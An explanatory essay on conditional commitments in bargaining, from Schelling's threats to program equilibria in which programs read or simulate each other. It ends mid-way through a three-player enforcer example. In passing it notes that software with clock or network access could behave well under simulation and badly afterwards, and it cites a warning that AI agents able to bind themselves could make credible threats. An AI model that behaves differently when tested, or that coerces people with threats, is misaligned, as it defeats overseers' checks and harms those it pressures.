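# Can a weaker party keep bargaining leverage over a stronger opponent that models it, through conditional commitments?

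## The two parties, the threat and the example game

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about parties who would both rather agree than fight, but who disagree about who gets how much. One of its oldest tools is the conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes one party's action depend on what the other party does. A union uses one when it binds itself to strike unless wages rise, as does a small country that rigs its oil fields to burn if a neighbour invades. The weaker party hopes to get more than it would without the commitment, and that extra is its leverage.

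It is far from obvious that such a threat should work against a stronger opponent. The strikers lose their wages, and the country that sets fire to its oil loses that oil. Once the employer has refused, or the army has crossed the border, carrying out the threat only adds to everyone's losses. So the weaker party should back down at that point, and a stronger party that foresees this should ignore the threat from the start. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a threat is useful only for influencing the other side's choice, there is no general reason to expect anyone to carry it out once that choice has been made.

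### The game

In the example game, two players, Strong and Weak, have 10 units to divide. Strong moves first and chooses either Share, which offers a split of 6 for Strong and 4 for Weak, or Take, which offers 9 and 1. Weak sees this choice and then either accepts the split by complying or resists. Resisting destroys 7 units, leaving Strong with 3 and Weak with nothing.

| | Weak complies | Weak resists |
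|---|---|---|
| Strong shares | 6, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Strong takes | 9, 1 | 3, 0 |

The first number in each cell is Strong's payoff and the second is Weak's. A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so it already includes any enjoyment Weak would get from revenge. We use ten units for convenience, and the argument doesn't depend on comparing Strong's payoffs with Weak's.

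A best response is whatever gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Weak's best response is always to comply, since complying brings 4 after Share and 1 after Take, while resisting brings 0 after either. Strong knows this, so it chooses Take, which gives it 9, over Share, which gives it 6. The resulting payoffs are (9, 1). These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

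The game has another Nash equilibrium. A strategy for Weak specifies a response to each of Strong's moves. Suppose Weak's strategy is "comply if Strong shares, otherwise resist", and Strong expects this. Strong then gets 6 from sharing and 3 from taking, so it shares. Weak gets 4, its highest possible payoff, and never has to carry out its threat to resist. This is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

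It is flawed because it rests on Weak doing something after Take that Weak would not want to do at that moment. John von Neumann's way of writing down a game, as a list of complete plans that the players choose all at once, hides this flaw because it leaves out the order of moves. Myerson credits the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with helping to bring game theorists back to descriptions of games that include the order of moves. Reinhard Selten and others then worked out stricter kinds of equilibrium, in which a plan has to make sense at every point where a player might have to act on it. Only (9, 1) passes this test. Weak's threat is not credible, because Strong has no reason to believe that Weak will carry it out.

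A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to when the player responds as well as possible. Weak can hold Strong to 3 by resisting whatever Strong does. Strong can hold Weak to 1 but no lower, because Weak can always comply. Without a commitment, Weak gets exactly its minimax value and Strong gets six units more than its own, so Weak can threaten to reduce Strong's payoff by at most six units.

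### Binding oneself

Now suppose Weak binds itself to the rule before Strong moves, in a way that Strong can see and Weak can't undo. Strong gets 6 if it shares and 3 if it doesn't, so it shares. Weak gets 4 instead of 1 without having to resist, and the difference of 3 is its leverage.

Weak needs only a small penalty to commit itself in this game. Schelling treats a firm commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to every course of action but one, and he points out that the penalty can be finite as long as it is large enough. After a Take, Weak gains only 1 by complying instead of resisting, so resisting becomes its best response if it has arranged to forfeit more than 1 for complying. The commitment can deter Strong even if Strong is not certain that Weak will resist. If Strong thinks that Weak will resist a Take with probability *q*, its expected payoff from taking is 9 − 6*q*, which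 is less than 6 when *q* is above one half.

The classic illustration is a house sale. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet gives the buyer leverage by making it true that he won't pay more. Schelling writes, in an often-quoted line, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school, then saw it repeatedly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he could write it up.

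If Schelling is right, several things that sound like bargaining strengths can be handicaps. Freedom to choose can be one, because it includes the freedom to give in. In his example, the American executive branch may concede point after point if its negotiating partners know it is free to settle, but it holds firm if Congress has fixed its position by law and will not meet again in time to change it.

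Schelling points out that the seller in the house story can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract of this kind may therefore only shift the haggling to the seller and the third party. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), describe sturdier commitment devices: machinery that retaliates without a human decision, an agent who is less reluctant to act than oneself, and the destruction of one's own line of retreat. A program that the other side can read is another such device, and the theory of program equilibrium deals with players who submit such programs. Each device can fail in its own way. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* deters nobody because the Soviets have not told the Americans about it, and a fully automatic response to attack will sooner or later respond to a false alarm. In the example game, Weak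 would lose its entire 4 if that happened.

Reputation can replace a commitment device when the same parties will meet again. Myerson shows how a player can sustain a promise or threat that is against its immediate interest, because breaking it would spoil the relationship in the next round. The example game is played only once, so Weak can't rely on reputation.

Making the commitment conditional also matters. Game theorists call the player who commits first, and whose commitment the other player observes, the Stackelberg leader. In some games, the leader only needs to commit to a single action unconditionally. In Slantchev's crisis game, each side can escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each gets −5; if only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1; if neither does, each gets 0. In the equilibrium he considers the realistic one, each side escalates with probability one fifth and expects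 −0.2. A player who can first destroy its own option of holding back gets 1, because the opponent must then choose between holding back for −1 and escalating for −5.

Weak, by contrast, gains nothing from an unconditional commitment. If it binds itself to comply, Strong takes. If it binds itself to resist, the payoffs are 3 and 0, and it has ruined itself for nothing. Binding itself to toss a coin between the two doesn't help either, because the chance of resistance is the same whether Strong shares or takes, so Strong may as well take. Strong has a reason to share only if Weak commits to a response that depends on what Strong does. Schelling draws this distinction between an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, and a threat, which fixes a course of reaction.

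### Threats and promises

Weak's rule is to resist after a Take and comply after a Share. Resisting is a threat in Schelling's sense, because Weak would prefer not to do it when the time came. If one would want to carry out the act anyway, Schelling suggests calling the announcement a warning. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, for example, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. Complying after a Share is also something Weak would want to do anyway, since it prefers 4 to 0, so it needs no binding promise.

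A real promise commits its maker to something it would rather get out of. Slantchev observes that the maker of a threat loses something when the threat fails, while the maker of a promise loses something when the promise succeeds, which gives a party with few resources a good reason to prefer threats. Schelling adds that the recipient of a promise may release its maker from it, but a threat is worthless if its target can do the same.

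A threat often fails unless its maker also makes a promise, as one of the games in *The Strategy of Conflict* shows. The target gets 5 if it defies the threat and the threatener backs down, and 1 if the threatener carries the threat out. If the target gives in, it gets 4 if the threatener then spares it and 0 if the threatener exploits it, which the threatener would prefer to do. The threat alone fails because a target that believes it still expects to be exploited if it gives in, and prefers 1 to 0. The threatener therefore has to commit both to punishing defiance and to sparing a target that gives in. Ransomware has this structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. It also warns that if AI agents can bind themselves to cooperation, they may be able to make credible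 threats as well.

Schelling eventually decided that threat and promise are best seen as names for two aspects of one tactic, selective and conditional self-commitment. In the example game, Weak doesn't need to commit itself to the promise, because it has no way to exploit a Strong that shares.

### Stronger in what?

One party may be able to do more harm than the other, predict the other better, or act sooner. A party can have one of these advantages without the others, though discussions of weak and strong parties often conflate them. For example, a country with an enormous army can be slow to decide and easy to predict.

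The ability to do harm is the advantage most people think of, but it matters least to the logic of threats. Schelling argues that the target of a threat compares only its own payoffs. Strong compares 6 with 3, and would do the same if Weak lost 50 units by resisting instead of 1. Weak would only need a larger forfeit, of more than 50 units, to make itself go through with resisting, though that may be hard to arrange. Schelling was answering Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook, which took a plausible threat to be one that hurts the other side more than the threatener. By that definition, a weaker party could usually make no plausible threat.

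Slantchev illustrates this with a stylised Cuban missile crisis in which the United States would lose 10 in a war and the Soviet Union would lose 5. Facing an American blockade, the Soviet Union respects it, because it loses 2 by doing so and would lose 5 if it ran the blockade and war followed. The larger American loss matters only for whether the United States would really fight. With these payoffs it would, because it would lose 15 by letting the Soviet ships through.

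Schelling concedes to the other view that if a fully committed threat might fail through error, the party that would suffer more from carrying it out has more reason not to make it. But he also distinguishes the power to hurt from ordinary military strength, writing in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that opposing strengths can cancel each other but pain does not. Weak may have no hope of winning a fight with Strong, but it only needs to be able to bring Strong down to 3.

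Better prediction is a less clear advantage for Strong. Schelling denied that intelligence always helps in bargaining, partly because the threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it. If Strong can read Weak completely, it will see through every bluff, but it will recognise a genuine commitment just as reliably, and Weak's commitment needs to be recognised to deter Strong. Strong's speed is a bigger problem for Weak, because we have so far assumed that Weak's rule was in place before Strong moved.

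So being less powerful does not by itself make Weak lose its 4 units. Its plan can still fail in three ways. First, Strong may predict Weak too well. Second, even if the device is perfect, Weak must first decide whether to switch it on, and Strong may be able to foresee that decision. Third, if Weak would leave the device off against an opponent that is sure to take regardless, Strong has a reason to become that opponent.

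Strong may instead commit before Weak does. Once Strong has bound itself to Take, Weak's best response is to comply and keep its payoff of 1. Schelling says a threat made after that point can only make the mutual disaster certain. Both sides can see this, so each wants to bind itself before it learns how the other is bound, which creates a commitment race. If both bind themselves this way, they end up at (3, 0).

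Strong may instead disarm Weak by destroying the device or Weak's means of resistance before Weak can carry out the threat. A more frightening threat can provoke such pre-emption. Schelling warned that, in nuclear deterrence, too great a capacity to strike an enemy by surprise might lead him to strike first to avoid losing his weapons.

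## How much a conditional commitment can win for the weaker party

A computer program is a convenient commitment device to study because it follows its text exactly and the other side can read that text to verify the commitment. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's text, then outputs an action or probabilities for choosing among actions. Neither player can change its program after submitting it. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

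This removes by assumption any doubt about whether Weak would really resist. What remains is how much a perfectly reliable threat is worth.

### A program that recognises its copy

The first program games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one common set of payoffs, the players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

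In an unpublished 1984 paper, Preston McAfee proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Howard (1988) independently found the same solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players who submit this program get 2 each, but a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1 because the program defects.

Howard's program can recognise a copy of itself without containing its own full text, which would have to contain that text again, and so on. The program has two parts, and the second is a quotation of the first. The first part checks that the opponent's program begins with the quoted text, then checks that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Only a copy passes both checks. Howard's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC. He also imagines a tournament between five of these programs and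 five that always defect, in which every program meets each of the others once. The self-recognising programs score 13 points each, and the defectors score 9.

Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz (2004) gave it its current name in *Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits both with extending it from the prisoner's dilemma to games in general. Weak needs this extension because its game with Strong is not a prisoner's dilemma and the two players have different actions to choose from.

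### Programs for Strong and Weak

Strong and Weak can still submit identical texts, as long as the text covers both roles. Tennenholtz's programs do this by looking up which player they are acting for. A text that produces the 6–4 split is:

```
IF the other player's program is identical to this one
    THEN  share (if acting for Strong)
          comply (if acting for Weak)
    ELSE  take (if acting for Strong)
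          resist (if acting for Weak)
```

If both players submit this text, Strong shares, Weak complies, and the payoffs are 6 for Strong and 4 for Weak. If Strong submits something else, Weak's program detects the difference and resists, which leaves Strong with 3 whatever Strong's program does. If Weak submits something else, Strong's program takes, and Weak gets at most 1. Either player would lose at least 3 by switching, so this is a program equilibrium.

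This game differs slightly from the original, in which Weak waited to see what Strong did. Now both programs act at once, and Weak's program responds to the text of Strong's program instead of to Strong's move. This matters when both sides have conditional rules. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The contradiction disappears if each rule responds to the text of the other rule instead of to the resulting action.

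The programs must also finish running. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows more general programs, but reduces a player's payoff according to how much computation time its program uses.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz shows that the same method works for any game with finitely many actions. A pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least its minimax value. A pair is feasible if the players can achieve it on average when each picks an action, possibly at random, independently of the other.

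The players can reach any such pair by both submitting the same program. The program contains each player's part in producing the pair, along with the action (or mix of actions) that holds each player down to its minimax value. It plays its part if the other player's program is identical and punishes the other player if not. A player who submits a different program therefore gets no more than its minimax value, and since the pair already gives it at least that much, it has nothing to gain.

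Nothing else is possible, for two reasons. The programs output actions of the original game, so they can't produce payoffs the game doesn't offer. And neither player has to accept less than its minimax value, because it can submit a program that ignores the opponent and plays the safest mix of actions. Von Neumann proved that this mix guarantees the minimax value in a two-player game. In the example game, the minimax values are 1 for Weak and 3 for Strong.

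A very similar result holds for games that the same players repeat indefinitely, where fear of punishment in later rounds deters them from deviating. It is called the "folk theorem" because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. Readable programs achieve the same effect in a single encounter, which helps Weak because it plays Strong only once.

### Harm sets the limit

Weak's gains are limited because an equilibrium has to leave Strong with at least as much as it would have if Weak resisted.

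Suppose Weak's resistance reduces Strong's payoff from 9 to 9 − *h*. In the example, *h* is 6. If Strong shares with probability *p* and Weak complies, Strong gets 9 − 3*p* on average and Weak gets 1 + 3*p*. So each unit Strong gives up goes to Weak, until Strong always shares and Weak gets 4. But Strong will give up no more than *h*, because it would otherwise rather let Weak resist. Weak can therefore get at most 1 + min(*h*, 3), where min(*h*, 3) is the smaller of *h* and 3.

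| Harm *h* | Strong's payoff if Weak resists | Most that Weak can get | Weak's greatest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

When *h* is 6, Weak can do twice as much harm as it needs to, because Strong gives up only 3 by sharing. But no outcome of the game gives Weak more than 4. If Strong could offer more generous splits of the 10 units, the same threat could win Weak as much as 7. Here, the extra harm is a margin for error in case Strong doubts that Weak will resist.

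When *h* is 2, Strong won't agree to share for certain, because sharing gives it 6 and taking gives it 7 even if Weak resists. But it can agree to share with probability two thirds, which gives Strong 7 on average and Weak 3. For this to work, Strong's program has to bind Strong to those odds, and Weak's program has to be able to read them. If Weak could see only Strong's actual move, a harm of 2 would win it nothing, because no threat could bring Strong's payoff from taking below 6.

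When *h* is 0, Strong can always get 9, and (9, 1) is the only outcome that gives Strong 9 without pushing Weak below its own minimax value. So if Weak can't threaten any harm, it gains nothing by this route beyond the 1 it already had, however it writes its program.

Harm here also includes withholding something that Strong wants. A striking union harms its employer by withholding labor, and in the prisoner's dilemma the copy-matching program punishes only by refusing to cooperate. A weaker party may therefore have a large *h* simply because the stronger party relies on it.

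### Contracts, lawyers and joint lotteries

Kalai and colleagues define commitment devices more broadly, to include a newspaper advertisement, a contract or a lawyer, as long as the device specifies an action for every device the other player might use. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring two flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, because a spouse who switches to a tough one makes the other spouse's lawyer aggressive too.

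Their commitment folk theorem improves on Tennenholtz's in games where the players do best by coordinating their random choices. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. The fair solution is to toss a coin for who gives way, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise independently can't do this, because they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. The best equal payoff they can get is 3⅛ each on average, by each fighting with probability five eighths.

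Kalai and colleagues reach 5 without an outside referee. Each player's device specifies a joint plan (a set of odds for the possible outcomes), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part, and use it to select an outcome according to the plan's odds. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other can't bias the result. If the plans differ, both players carry out their fallback actions, which in equilibrium hold the opponent to its minimax value.

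A joint lottery gives Weak no advantage over independent randomising. Resisting leads to the same payoffs whether Strong shares or takes, so the two players can reach every average payoff of a joint lottery by randomising independently. Kalai and colleagues write that the potential of voluntary conditional commitments is "essentially unlimited", but they mean within the feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minimax value. The most Weak can get is still 1 + min(*h*, 3).

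Commitment is voluntary in the model, in the sense that each player can play the original game without committing to anything, and the other side's device then can't detect which action it has chosen. Strong still can't escape Weak's commitment by declining to use a device and taking. Weak's device responds to a refusal as it does to a mismatch, by resisting, so Strong gets 3. Strong also gets no credit for sharing without a device, because Weak's device has to respond the same way whether an uncommitted Strong shares or takes.

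### Many equilibria

Weak could get these payoffs, but it isn't guaranteed them, because (9, 1) is also a program equilibrium. Suppose Strong submits a program that always takes and Weak submits one that always complies. Strong can't gain by switching programs because it already has the highest payoff in the game. Weak can't gain either. Strong's program takes regardless, so switching to a program that resists would reduce Weak's payoff from 1 to 0.

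Any payoffs between (9, 1) and (6, 4) are also possible. For instance, if a matching pair of programs makes Strong share half of the time, the average payoffs are 7.5 and 2.5. Some equilibria are wasteful. Suppose that under the agreed text Strong shares, but Weak still resists with probability three quarters. Strong then gets 3.75 on average and Weak gets 1. Neither has a reason to leave this arrangement, because Strong would get 3 by leaving and Weak would get at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists this as a general drawback of games between fully transparent players, which tend to have many equilibria, some much worse for one or all of the players than those of the original game.

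Tennenholtz's theorem therefore shows what Weak might win, but gives no reason to expect that outcome. Both players must submit the same program text, and they disagree about which one, so their dispute over the split becomes a dispute over the program. If Weak submits the program for (6, 4) while Strong submits the one for (7.5, 2.5), the texts don't match, so Weak resists, Strong takes, and they end up at (3, 0).

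Kalai and colleagues illustrate this problem with a property sale. An estate agent has a large stack of contracts, buyer and seller may each sign any of them, and the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to choose the same contract if they can talk beforehand, even though nothing they say is binding. That seems right for buyers and sellers who mostly want to close the deal. It is less reassuring for Weak, because talking helps people find a contract that both want, while Strong has an incentive to announce that it will only sign the one for (9, 1).

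### One device or two

Weak's prospects look much better if it is the only one with a device. Suppose Strong must choose a plain action, while Weak has a program whose response can depend on that action. If Strong reads the program first, it shares and Weak gets 4, as before. If Strong must choose without reading the program, (9, 1) is again an equilibrium alongside (6, 4), because Strong may expect a program that always complies, and Weak may expect Strong to take. None of the in-between splits are equilibria. If Strong took with any positive probability, Weak's best program would comply when it did, and Strong would then do better to take every time.

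If Strong also has a commitment device, it can make demands too. It can bind itself to take, or to share only half of the time, and the full range of equilibria becomes possible. A binding, readable program no longer guarantees Weak a payoff of 4, because Strong has one too and both players submit at the same time.

However, Strong's device can sometimes help Weak. A threat too small to win the whole concession, as when *h* is 2, can still win part of it, but only if Strong can commit to giving that part.

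Strong doesn't need a *conditional* device for any of this. To reach (6, 4), Strong could submit a program containing only the word "share", and Weak could submit one that complies if Strong's program is exactly that word and resists otherwise. Strong gets 3 if it submits anything else. Strong doesn't need to guard against cheating, because Weak already gets the highest payoff available to it.

### Why exact matching is fragile

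Even this version has the same weakness as all the programs above, because Weak's program checks how Strong's program is written and not what it does. Suppose Strong gives in completely and submits a program that shares no matter what, but writes it as "always share". Weak's program resists because the text isn't what it requires. Strong loses 3 units and Weak loses all 4, although Strong was offering exactly what Weak wanted.

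Howard saw this problem in his own program. Adding a few spaces to one of its lines produces another program that recognises itself but not the original. A population of such programs would divide into groups that cooperate internally and defect against each other because of differences in spacing. Howard notes that similar divisions occur in the real world. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call equilibria of this kind "extremely fragile" for the same reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, giving the example of someone from a different community writing a slightly different version.

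Some of the rigidity is avoidable. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the game in question, so that the programs can differ in every other respect. He also notes that two different programs can recognise each other without either recognising itself, so Strong and Weak wouldn't need a shared text. Weak could also accept a long list of texts, but it would have to finish the list before Strong submits its program, and there are endless ways to write a program that shares. Kalai and colleagues avoid the spacing problem only by fixing in advance which devices exist and how each responds to the others. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* observes that devices that respond to the other device's identity can't cooperate robustly with different devices that would make the same decisions.

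Weak's program could instead predict what Strong's program will do, either by running it or by searching for a proof about its behaviour. Oesterheld compared the copy-matching program with four programs that do this in the prisoner's dilemma, one by running the opponent and three by searching for proofs. With suitable settings, any two of those four cooperate with each other, despite working on quite different principles. When any of them plays the copy-matching program, both defect.

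## Commitments that run the other side's program

Weak's device can run a copy of Strong's program to learn what it will do, instead of comparing its text. This is called simulation. The device gives its own text to Strong's program as input and waits for the output. It complies if the output is Share and resists if it is Take. Spacing and wording no longer matter, so the programs "share" and "always share" get the same response from Weak because they lead to the same action.

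The method is straightforward if only one side uses it. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked out much of this approach, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that it would work if the players submitted their programs one after the other. But if both submit programs at once that each run the other's, Weak's program starts a copy of Strong's, which starts a copy of Weak's, and so on. Each copy has to wait for the one it started, so none of them ever finishes.

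### A small chance of acting without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a little randomness. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies whatever that program does. A version for Weak is:

```
WITH PROBABILITY ε
    comply
OTHERWISE
    run Strong's program with this program as its input
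    IF it shares  THEN  comply
    IF it takes   THEN  resist
```

Suppose Strong submits the mirror image, which shares immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs Weak's program, sharing if that program complies and taking if it resists. Weak's program will probably start a copy of Strong's, which will probably start a copy of Weak's, and so on. Each copy has a chance ε of acting without starting another, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last copy shares or complies, so the copy that started it cooperates too, and so on back to the original programs. The payoffs are 6 and 4 however long the chain was.

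The immediate action has to be the cooperative one. If the two programs used Take and Resist instead, those actions would pass up the chain in the same way, and the players would end up at (3, 0).

The chain contains exactly *k* simulations with probability (1 − ε)^*k* × ε, so the average is (1 − ε)/ε. When ε is 0.1, the average is 9, and just under 1% of chains contain more than 43. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times as a drawback of the approach. Most of the work is repetitive, though, and Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the chain's length at random and work out the result without running every copy.

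Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's immediate action corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's simulated move stands in for the previous one. Other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move can be turned into programs in the same way. They keep their properties, including the same degree of exploitability.

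Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, even when it could profit by defecting. Weak loses nothing by this because 4 is its highest payoff. Strong would lose 3 units by using the mirror-image program against a Weak that always complies, so it has little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

### How large can ε be?

If Strong submits a program that always takes, Weak complies with probability ε and resists otherwise. Strong's average payoff is 9ε + 3(1 − ε), or 3 + 6ε. Sharing gives Strong 6, so if ε is at most one half, the threat of resistance deters it from always taking.

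| ε | Strong's payoff from always taking | Average simulations against the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 3.06 | 99 |

A smaller ε makes the threat stronger but the chain longer. The upper limit on ε depends on the game. It is two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma in Oesterheld's 2022 note, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4.

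Strong can also take only occasionally. Suppose its program draws a random number each time it runs and takes with a small probability *q*. Weak's simulation draws a different number from the real run, so Weak sometimes resists when Strong is actually sharing, and sometimes complies when Strong is taking. Strong loses 3 in the first case, with probability about (1 − ε)*q*, and gains 3 in the second, with probability about *q*, so on average it comes out slightly ahead.

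When ε is 0.1, Strong does best by taking about 5.6% of the time. This raises its average payoff by less than 0.01 but lowers Weak's from 4 to about 3.6. So (6, 4) is not quite an equilibrium with this device. The prisoner's dilemma above doesn't have this problem, because the opponent's defection lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever that player does. In this game, resistance lowers Strong's payoff by 6 when Strong takes and by only 3 when it shares.

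Weak can close the gap by running Strong's program twice, with separate random numbers, and resisting if the program takes in either run. This roughly doubles the chance that Weak resists a program that takes only occasionally. Strong's best response is then to always share, whenever ε is at most one half.

Cooper and colleagues use two runs in the same way in a trust game. One player has $3 and can keep it or send it. Sending doubles the money, and the recipient either keeps all $6 or returns $4. The recipient submits a program that always returns the $4. The sender's program runs it twice and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times. Neither player can gain by switching programs. The method relies on the recipient's program not running the sender's, because the number of copies could then grow without end.

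### What Weak has to be able to compute

Strong may have far more computing power than Weak, but Weak's device only has to run the program Strong submits, not reproduce the reasoning behind it. Strong could spend a year on a supercomputer deciding whether to submit "share" or "take", and Weak could run either one in a single step.

Weak also doesn't need to understand the program. Cooper and colleagues see this as an advantage over searching for proofs about what a program will do, which may be impossible if the program is a large neural network.

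Strong could still make things difficult for Weak by submitting the supercomputer's whole deliberation as its program, to run when the game begins. A calculation that takes a minute on Strong's machines might take a year on Weak's. Strong could also submit a program that never halts. The theory mostly sets these cases aside. Oesterheld assumes either that every program halts or that a program that doesn't halt counts as playing a default action, such as defecting. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined if the programs don't halt. For their more general results, they also exclude programs that deliberately loop forever after detecting a wrong action.

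A practical answer is for Weak's device to resist unless Strong's program returns Share within a fixed number of steps. Strong then gains no more from a slow program that eventually takes than from a fast one that takes, and it can avoid resistance by submitting a simple program that shares. Weak therefore needs enough computing power to run at least one program that shares, but not every program Strong could write.

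The device resists when time runs out. If it complied instead, Strong could get 9 by submitting a slow program that ends in Take.

The time limit puts Weak at risk if Strong doesn't know about it or can't simplify its own program. Weak might resist and lose its 4 units when Strong would have shared after a longer calculation. The limit also has to be long enough for the chain of simulations that starts if Strong's program runs Weak's. With ε at 0.1 on both sides and a limit long enough for 43 simulations, Weak would resist by accident just under 1% of the time.

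In a program game, Strong's program can't be written to share when Weak tests it and take when the game is real, because it can't distinguish the two. Its action depends only on its own text, the text of Weak's program and some random numbers. When Weak simulates it, Weak supplies its actual text and random numbers of the same kind, so nothing in the input identifies the run as a simulation. The program can still act differently in the real game by chance, which is why occasional taking was a problem.

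Real software is harder to test because it may have access to a clock, a network connection or stored records. A program that checks these could behave well in the simulation and badly afterwards. Weak would then have to simulate Strong's environment as well as its program, or accept only programs without such access.

### A repeated game inside the programs

Oesterheld's program runs only one simulation and reacts to a single action. Adding more simulations brings back the halting problem. If a program simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε, each copy starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below one half, copies appear faster than they finish, which Cooper and colleagues call "a hydra of simulations". With ε at 0.1, the whole process halts with probability 1/9.

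Their solution is to make all the copies halt together. The programs have access to a shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program does the following:

1. It counts the numbers on the list before the first one that is below ε. This count is *T*. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, then *T* is 2.
2. If *T* is 0, it acts without running any simulations.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on the list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on until it has removed *T* numbers.
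4. It treats the resulting actions as the history of a repeated game and chooses its next action accordingly.

Removing numbers from the list lowers *T*, so the simulated programs have fewer earlier rounds to look back on, and those with none act immediately. The chain of simulations is at most *T* levels deep.

The programs are in effect playing what Cooper and colleagues call a "mental repeated game", which ends after each round with probability ε. Only the final round is actually played, and the earlier ones are simulated. A program has access to the players' moves in earlier rounds but not to whether a later round will follow, so it can't determine whether it is in a simulation. On average, players get the same payoff from the program game as from one round of the repeated game.

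This lets Weak's program remember earlier rounds and resist if Strong took in any of them. Strong gains 3 in the round when it takes but loses at least 3 in every later round. There are (1 − ε)/ε later rounds on average, which is at least one when ε is at most one half, so Strong can't gain by taking. Taking only occasionally doesn't help it either. The programs can detect when a simulated program uses private random numbers instead of the shared list, and Weak can resist then too. With a shared list, (6, 4) is therefore an exact equilibrium.

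The same holds in general, for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. They can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax value, including payoffs that require a joint lottery. Apart from payoffs exactly at the minimax value, this matches what copy-matching programs can achieve, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone writes their program.

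These programs need more computation than Oesterheld's. If they run every simulation from scratch, their average running time is infinite for small ε, even though they halt with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates, because there is only one distinct simulation per player in each round. Storing and reusing the results makes the average running time manageable.

The players also need a way to generate the shared list. Each could put a random string of digits, called a seed, in its program, and the programs could combine these seeds. As in the joint lotteries of Kalai and colleagues, one randomly chosen seed is enough to prevent bias. But a finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so there has to be a last possible round. A program that detects it is in that round can rule out being in a simulation and safely take. Cooper and colleagues hope that sufficiently long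 seeds would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question to future work.

Filan worries about how much the players have to agree on in advance, since there are many public sources of randomness and many ways to use them. The programs still halt if the players choose different values of ε, but the neat correspondence with a repeated game is lost. If the players use different lists, they effectively have no shared randomness.

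In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer take a more centralised approach, giving the players a joint device that simulates their interaction before they act. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players have such a device too, and so on. Cooper and colleagues report that this also yields a full folk theorem, and that their own programs are roughly a version of it in which each player runs its own simulations.

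### Who defected first?

Memory becomes essential when a threat depends on more than one party. If a weak party relies on an ally or outside enforcer, for example, that helper has to know whom to punish.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1, the enforcer, can do nothing or transfer 3 from one of the other players to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

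Player 2 would gain 5 by defecting. A fine from player 1 and a retaliatory defection by player 3 would each reduce its payoff by 3, for a total of 6, so players 1 and 3 can deter player 2 only if they both respond.

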